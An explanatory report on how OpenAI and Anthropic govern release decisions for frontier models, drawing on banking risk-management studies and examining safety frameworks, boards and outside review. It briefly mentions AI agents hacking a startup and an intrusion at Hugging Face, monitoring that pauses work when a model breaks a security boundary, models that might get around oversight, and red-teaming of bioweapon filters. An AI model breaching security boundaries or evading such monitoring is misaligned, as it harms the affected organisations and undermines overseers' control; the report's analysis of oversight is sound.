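A company can reduce the danger without refusing access by giving different auditors different levels of access, making them work in a secure room, or limiting how much they can see and for how long. OpenAI similarly limited how long and at what rate Apollo Research could read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company still refuses, Gomez and colleagues would have the auditors offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. In the imaginary company, an auditor who saw only policies and procedures would find excellent rules for reporting test scores but not the repeated tests, which would show up only in the logs or in conversations with staff.

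Schuett later wrote about internal audit at AI developers, and Gomez and colleagues take three obstacles from that work: friction with launch schedules, a shortage of people with the right technical knowledge, and the difficulty of staying independent inside a fast-moving company run by its founders. The last is probably the hardest to solve through organizational design, because a founder who controls the board can replace the directors who protect the auditors.

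### Did strong risk officers protect banks in 2008?

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. Companies implement it so differently that researchers struggle to compare them, and nobody can randomly assign companies to adopt it. Some studies suggest that internal audit helps. In a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, although their perceptions might be inaccurate.

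Banking offers better evidence on chief risk officers and board risk committees, because the 2008 financial crisis hit banks with very different arrangements at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets. They scored each company on six features and used a statistical procedure to combine the scores into one index. The features were whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average.

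Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% across the whole sample. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008. An index higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation) went with tail risk about 11% lower and return on assets 89% higher, relative to the sample average. The researchers urge caution about the size of these differences, because a simple comparison during a crisis can't account for every difference between banks.

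The study also compared each bank with itself over time, from 1995 to 2010. In that comparison, the same rise in the index was associated with about 13% lower tail risk. For an average bank, this would be a modest improvement, from a fall of about 4.7% on its worst days to about 4.1%.

Strong risk management may not have caused the difference, because cautious banks may have chosen both strong risk management and lower risk. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a lasting attitude to risk shaped both their losses and their risk functions. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's risk management index from changes at other banks of similar size after 1998, which should not reflect the bank's own attitude. The link with lower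 tail risk remained. They conclude that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result, but accept that these changes probably explain some of it.

Another result fits less well with the idea that risk managers kept their banks out of trouble. If they had, their banks should have held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis. The figures showed this at first, but the link disappeared after an adjustment for the very largest banks, which held disproportionately more of these securities.

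Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at a wider group of 372 US banks and measured their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Neither having a chief risk officer on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a significant difference to those returns. But banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, and those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. This result is fragile because data on reporting lines were available for only 85 banks, where just seven chief risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive.

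Conventional signs of good governance did not help either. In some of the analyses by Aebi and colleagues, banks with more independent directors had lower returns, possibly because those directors had pressed managers to pursue profits for shareholders before the crash. An independent board may still encourage risk-taking if the people it represents want it.

Both studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came closer to an experiment, because it required US bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared changes in risk at banks that had to make these changes with changes in risk at other banks, and compared banks on either side of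 the size thresholds. It found no evidence that either a risk committee or a chief risk officer changed how much risk banks took.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) could not run the threshold comparison for chief risk officers because too few banks had between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets. An earlier version of their paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that risk fell after the law passed, but another part of the law or the end of the crisis could have caused the drop.

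Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, suggest how to reconcile these results. Banks that the law forced to create a risk committee did not become less risky, but banks that had created one voluntarily had lower risk, especially where the committee had more expertise. In interviews for the paper, committee chairs described active monitoring and said that tasks required by regulators took up much of their time. Chairs have a reason to describe their own committees as active, but the complaint about time is plausible.

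### Do three lines blur responsibility?

Banks used the three lines model before 2008, and many still took disastrous risks. Schuett collects the main criticisms of the model. Arndorfer and Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, listed four weaknesses: companies rewarded risk owners more for profit than for caution, risk specialists worked too closely with them, those specialists often lacked the knowledge to challenge them, and the quality of audits depended on the individual auditors. Others object that the extra layers cost money and slow decisions.

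The criticism most relevant to a release decision is that the model blurs responsibility and creates false comfort. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In the imaginary launch, the head of research might relax, expecting the chief risk officer to catch any mistake, while the chief risk officer assumes the evaluators tested the right version.

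Defenders reply that a well-run version prevents this. The IIA insists that risk owners remain responsible whatever the specialists do, and Schuett wants one named executive responsible for the risks and another for the process. Clear roles can also expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. For catastrophic risks, Schuett prefers too much overlap to a gap. He is unconvinced by proposals to add a fourth or fifth line, which would include outside supervisors, partly because critics of the original model have warned that more lines would make it too complicated.

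He also points out that past scandals may reflect poor implementation rather than a flaw in the model. That may be true, but supporters can explain away any failure this way, which makes the model hard to test. It is more useful to ask which features make a particular arrangement work. The bank studies help a little here, suggesting that a chief risk officer's standing and a committee's expertise matter more than whether the post or committee exists. By 2008, all the banks Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a chief risk officer.

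### How far does the banking evidence apply to AI?

Ellul and Yerramilli start from the idea that bank executives and traders can improve short-term results by taking risks that rarely materialise but do great damage when they do. An AI executive deciding whether to launch a borderline model faces the same temptation. In both industries, the market may not reward caution until something goes wrong. For banks, the index was linked to better share returns only during the crisis years.

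The outcomes at banks and AI developers are much less alike. The bank studies measure losses to the banks themselves, mostly through share prices and profits. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mainly on outsiders, so a risk committee that protects shareholders well might still accept too much danger to the public. Banks can also estimate risk from long records of defaults and market crashes, while a chief risk officer at an AI developer has to judge dangers that have never occurred, using tests whose reliability is in doubt. Schuett adds that AI companies are unusually focused on research and that their technology can cause a wider range of harms, so even strong evidence from other industries might not transfer.

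The Dodd-Frank results matter most for the Code of Practice, because a developer that appoints a chief risk officer mainly to earn the Code's presumption is much like a bank that created a risk committee because the law required it, and those banks did not become safer. The comparison is inexact because the banks just above the size thresholds were far smaller than the industry's giants, and a frontier developer, whose risks are complicated and unfamiliar, may have more use for a specialist committee. Even so, an organisation chart showing all three lines is weak evidence that anyone will challenge the head of research. Better evidence would be a chief risk officer who reports to the board and ranks among the company's best-paid executives, and a committee whose members understand the tests.

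## Who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each model, and the chief executive or a designate then decides. The group is the nearest equivalent to a chief risk officer, a role that neither of OpenAI's two safety frameworks mentions. Above them, a committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board can halt a release, a power that OpenAI confirmed in agreements with two state attorneys general in October 2025.

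### How a release moves through the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers every frontier model that the company plans to release and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only employees will use them. It also covers existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI publishes the weights. A small update is covered only if it brings an unexpectedly large jump in ability. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies, which is one of the few questions on which it has the final say.

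The group also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It then reads two staff reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose better ones or different release conditions, but it is supposed to keep such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

When the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protections stronger than the other company's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these demanding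 conditions.

Besides making the final decision, leadership accepts whatever risk remains and provides the resources for safeguards. Leadership can act without the group, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This rule is sensible, since a committee that could stall indefinitely would have a veto that nobody had chosen to give it. But the rule also applies outside emergencies, for which the framework has a separate fast-track procedure, so in principle leadership could approve an ordinary launch before the group had finished its review.

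Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew. The position of chair rotates, and the chair makes the final decision when the group needs one. The framework doesn't list the members or reserve places for people from outside research and product. In the three lines model, the group does second-line work, but its members depend on the people they advise for reappointment, and some may run the activities whose risks they judge.

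Two provisions make the group harder to ignore. OpenAI promises to document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who rejects a recommendation therefore leaves an internal record, although the public may never see it.

The framework describes the board's role only briefly, and OpenAI wrote that description six months before it restructured. The agreements from the restructuring are now the better guide to the powers of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

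### The committee's powers after the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. State law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI instead proposed keeping the nonprofit in control and turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

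The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, not the company. The committee oversees safety and security in how OpenAI develops and deploys models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require further safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally block it.

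This last power goes beyond the EU code and the state laws, none of which requires a safety veto. The committee could stop a model that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended and the chief executive had approved. The power is also harder to remove than a company policy, because OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

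It is less clear when the company must ask the committee first. An "effective approval right" could mean that every release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can step in when it wants to. The memorandum ties the right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring and to a September 2024 board resolution, but does not set out either in full. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring. The best public clue is the May 2026 testimony of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays, and he referred to its "final review" of models, which suggests it normally sees a model before release.

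The agreements also require the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The California text does not mention executives, although under the Preparedness Framework an executive makes the release decision. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is bound because he also sits on the company's board, but it's unclear how far the restriction applies to his decisions as a manager.

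### Two boards with almost the same members

Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On paper, this is its strongest means of control. But in October 2025 the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who serves only on the nonprofit's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain's campaign, argued that this overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. If the nonprofit's directors thought the company's directors had mishandled a safety decision, nearly all of them would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

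Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he must receive the same information as its directors. But only the chair of his own committee has to stay off the company's board. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who served on just one board, so every other member of his committee was also a director of the company whose releases it reviews.

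The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap slightly by requiring at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. The two directors OpenAI added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each.

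Even with a second independent director, most of the nonprofit's directors would also sit on the company's board. Those shared directors may hear about problems earlier because they attend the company's meetings. But the mission-only rule then depends on them setting aside, for some decisions, the commercial interests they weigh in others.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, but he also said the company had not pushed back, so the testimony doesn't show what would happen if a chief executive resisted.

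A more practical worry is the committee's capacity. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. However, the California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the critics suggest. Still, the banking studies suggest that a committee's expertise matters more than its existence, and this committee appears to rely on the company's own staff for its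 analysis.

Not For Private Gain assessed each of OpenAI's twenty commitments to the attorneys general. It judged that OpenAI had met five and presumed that it was meeting another eight, including the approval right, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It called three "potentially noncompliant", including the mission-only rule and the duty to resource the nonprofit, and rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group had campaigned against the restructuring, but its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "a substantial improvement" on the company's original plan.

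### Which responsibilities does OpenAI assign?

OpenAI published its second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for Californian and EU regulators on 28 May 2026. Section 6 allocates responsibility in less than a page. One of OpenAI's US companies is responsible for complying with the California law, and an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible for complying with the Code.

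Of the Code's four responsibilities, section 6 gives only oversight to a specific body.

| Responsibility in the Code | Who holds it under section 6 | Closest role elsewhere in OpenAI's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, "for EU purposes" | The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Ownership | Nobody named | The chief executive or a designate, who accepts the remaining risk |
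| Support and monitoring | Nobody named, although the company conducts "legal and compliance reviews" | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Assurance | Nobody named | Outside audits of security controls, and an audit and risk committee on the company's board |

The choice of the Irish board is surprising because the committee that can halt a release belongs to the nonprofit in the United States. Section 6 does not name the Irish directors or explain what they can do if they think a model is too dangerous. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they seem unlikely to block a launch that the parent had approved. However, OpenAI does present material changes to the framework to both the Irish board and the committee.

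Section 6 refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive and the advisory group their powers. The appendix fills part of the gap, since the person who accepts the remaining risk appears to own it, and the advisory group supports and monitors the process. But neither document names an executive who monitors systemic risk without also running research or product, which is the firmest condition in the Code's model arrangement. The newer framework lists several senior staff, including a chief compliance officer, a general counsel and a head of preparedness, but only as people who may propose changes to the document.

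Assurance is the largest gap. Neither document mentions an internal audit unit. Outside firms certify OpenAI's information security, including the protection of model weights, but not whether dangerous-capability test results reach the advisory group unaltered. OpenAI promised California that its board would have an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

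From the published summary alone, an outsider can't tell who at OpenAI, apart from the chief executive, would answer for a failure to manage systemic risk. The full version, which goes to the AI Office, may name a person for every role. OpenAI can also satisfy the Code without adopting the arrangement the Code sets out as a model.

### Is the newer framework weaker?

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "a watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The newer document is the one SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow, so the critics argue that there is good reason to doubt how firmly OpenAI is committed to promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

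They list four differences between the Preparedness Framework and the newer document. The newer document leaves out the framework's instruction to halt development of a Critical model. The framework has the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, while the newer document mentions the group mainly as a source of recommendations. The framework promises work with outside testers, but the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The framework also applies to models used inside the company, while the newer document mostly covers external releases and includes internal use "in some cases" where a model might get around oversight.

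The first and last of these are substantial. An instruction to halt development binds the company before any customer is waiting, and a model can do harm before release, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed. The newer document allows continued development only where the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI defines what is acceptable. The difference over outside testing is smaller than it appears, because the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to such tests only if the company thinks a model warrants them and "when available and feasible".

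The newer document is broader in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which that framework treats as a research subject without setting thresholds. It also counts much smaller disasters as severe. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no risk levels for it, so the document commits the company to little on manipulation.

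According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The newer one presents the relevant parts for regulators. This account is coherent, and most companies keep their legal filings separate from their internal ambitions. It also confirms the critics' main point, since a regulator would find the practices that go beyond the law hardest to enforce. However, a regulator could argue that the reference to Appendix B makes the older framework's decision process part of the newer one.

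OpenAI promised to review the older document, from April 2025, and consider updating it at least once a year. The company also expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level, but the April 2025 text was still in force when OpenAI gave its Astra model that rating on 1 September 2026. The text gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't reflect the committee's power to halt releases or the existence of two boards.

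OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By then it had already introduced new security and monitoring requirements outside the framework. Under one of them, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive first. This gives ordinary staff unusual power, since elsewhere in OpenAI's process a model usually moves forward once leadership is satisfied.

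### Reorganising the safety staff

The framework depends on the people who run the tests and write the reports. OpenAI reorganised them in July 2026, moving its safety work back into the research organisation. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left at the same time, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The first version of the Preparedness Framework gave the team the technical work (OpenAI, 2023). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks,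 and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff now lead the work by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

The formal process may not have changed. The April 2025 version of the framework never mentions a Preparedness team, and the Safety Advisory Group can still consider all of a model's risks together. But the group depends on the reports it receives. If the people assessing a model's hacking ability work alongside the people building the model, they have moved closer to the first line, where staff own the risk and want the project to succeed.

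There is also a case for the change. TNW points out that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and that the team's members may know less about the models than the engineers do. Specialists who work inside a development team can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Institute of Internal Auditors also allows companies to blend risk specialists with risk owners. But this arrangement can leave nobody outside the project to check the result, and OpenAI has not publicly described an internal audit function that would do so.

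The reporting lines above the head of safety matter for the same reason. In August, Amelia Glaese, speaking for the company, told reporters that people could not resume their work until it met the stricter rules for training, "as long as it takes". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* gives her title as vice president of research and safety. A single executive with both jobs has the authority to make researchers comply, which may be why the pause held. But if that executive also runs core research, someone else would have to monitor systemic risk under the Code's model arrangement.

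OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of attractive products. OpenAI, which is preparing to go public, describes the latest changes as streamlining. TNW notes that nobody appears to have lost a job in the Preparedness reorganisation, and that OpenAI slowed work on Astra only days later.

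### Outside assessors

The four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 could provide some of the missing assurance, because they may see test results before an executive summarises them.

How much outside reviews add depends largely on their publication terms. The most serious limit in Apollo Research's terms is on publishing employees' statements unless OpenAI attests to them or they are independently confirmed. This matters because an account of how an executive overruled the safety staff may exist only in the memories of the people involved.

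Under the Code, assurance is meant for the board. An assessor's report could give Kolter's part-time committee its first detailed account of a model's risks from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

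## Who decides at Anthropic?

Two executives at Anthropic decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who puts the company's safety framework into practice. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees elect most of the board, usually learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required in only one situation, which depends on the executives' reasons for the decision.

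Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote completely for version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break the law.

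### From risk assessment to decision

Anthropic's process centres on its Risk Report, which covers all the company's public models at once, whereas OpenAI's process follows one model at a time. The report also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described, either from automated research or from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend). Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed.

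Anthropic specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Amodei and the officer receive the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust, so directors can normally read staff objections only after the executives have decided.

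The policy has much less detail on decisions made between reports. The officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant or what the officer must see before approving them. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, so the public explanation may come months after employees began using the model.

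| Decision | Who must approve it | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|
| Development or deployment of a model, where relevant | The Responsible Scaling Officer | None specified |
| An ordinary Risk Report, and the plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the Trust receive it afterwards |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals | The board and the Trust | The chief executive and the officer review it first |
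| Choice of outside reviewers | The Trust | Anthropic consults the board |
| A change to the policy | The board | The chief executive and the officer propose it, and the board consults the Trust |

The board and the Trust must both consent only in the situation in the third row, where Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning that its models add little danger beyond what other companies' models already pose. The two executives can approve the report and inform the board if they conclude that a new model is not very dangerous in itself, but they need the consent of both bodies if they conclude that the danger is high and rival models are just as bad. An executive who wants to avoid delay therefore has a reason to reach the first conclusion. The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison with other companies' models played a "major role".

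### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026). Besides approving decisions, the officer proposes policy changes, reviews major contracts, makes sure that safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy in unclear cases.

The policy requires Amodei and McCandlish to decide jointly and has no rule for breaking a tie, so McCandlish could apparently block a plan by withholding approval. On paper, this makes the officer's position stronger than that of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the policy does not specify who appoints or can dismiss the officer. If Amodei could replace an officer who disagreed with him, the power to refuse would be much weaker.

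It is unclear whether McCandlish also runs research. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that he leads "much of our safety work" and mentioned no other role. The policy does not bar the officer from running research, whereas the Code of Practice's model arrangement would. Leading safety work can also create a conflict of interest if the officer judges safeguards that their own teams built.

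He is also a co-founder, which gives him far more standing in the company than a hired risk manager would have. The studies of banks in 2008 linked a risk officer's standing to lower risk. But he has a large personal stake in the company's success, as does Amodei, so neither of the two people who accept a model's risks is independent of the founding group.

The officer is subject to some checks. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to someone other than the officer, including a board member if the report concerns the officer. About once a year, an outside firm must review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

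Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company fell short of the first version's requirements. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in others it left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that none of these lapses created more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but it also shows how easily a company can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it.

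### When must outsiders review a Risk Report?

Outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research) and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each determine that the public version omits such information. At least 200 employees also see the complete report and can complain if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance could see the complete report.

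Anthropic's threshold can be met in either of two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or there could be "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much to its research. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

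Anthropic has changed this definition repeatedly. In the July revision, it clarified that it has not crossed the threshold if progress stays level or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This fits the purpose of detecting runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research without Anthropic having crossed the threshold.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report* says the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The executives have normally approved the report by then, so a review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current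 one.

Anthropic has sought reviews even when the policy did not require them. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report, from February 2026, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its wording and how broad its questions were. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR and Anthropic disagreed on this issue again in November.

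Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. The review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's models are trustworthy, because Claude is one of them.

The same report disclosed that the filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. Risk Reports can evidently reveal facts that embarrass the company, but the public learned of the eleven-month gap in filtering four months after it ended.

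### What did version 3 give up?

The most important commitment Anthropic removed was its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this public commitment, which did not depend on what competitors were doing.

Version 3 divides the old requirements into what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the industry list says developers should make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own, more modest list includes ambitious security projects, complete logs of important development work and tests of its models' behaviour. The company aims to advance the industry recommendations but "cannot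 commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance the safeguards that future models would need. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap instead sets nonbinding goals, and the company publicly grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is useful safety work, although Anthropic chose the goal and decided whether it had met it.

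Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, since the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

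These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Whether a pause reduces total risk then depends on what rivals do.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued against the change because people had relied on the old promises, and breaking them made it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic or for companies and governments to coordinate. He still credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside Anthropic, argued that it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments. He had not worked there when the company made them.

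The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a new policy might be wiser and still break a promise. Anthropic's competition argument is strongest when rivals are close behind, which is also when keeping the old promise would have put it at the greatest disadvantage and when outsiders most needed to be able to rely on that promise. In a second article on the new policy, Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he thought the approvals it requires from executives, the board and the Trust were among its most important parts.

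Version 3 still requires delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good. The policy does not require delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close in capability and some are careless or secretive.

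Anthropic is no longer obliged to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, but it may choose to, as a revision in April made explicit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported incorrectly that the company would not stop in that case. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026.

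### The Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's owners and directors could override the two executives. Anthropic described who controls the company in its 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that month that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost every other question, a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

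Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. They could not vote out the directors for delaying a profitable model, which protects cautious managers, but they also could not force reckless managers to slow down. The public would depend on the trustees, the directors the trustees choose, and the founders themselves to do that.

The Trust's strongest power is choosing directors. It can pick people who care about safety, and a board can normally replace a chief executive, but this influence is slow and indirect. Apart from the rule on marginal risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy does not let the trustees halt a particular release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one, but nearly all its members also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent of their company.

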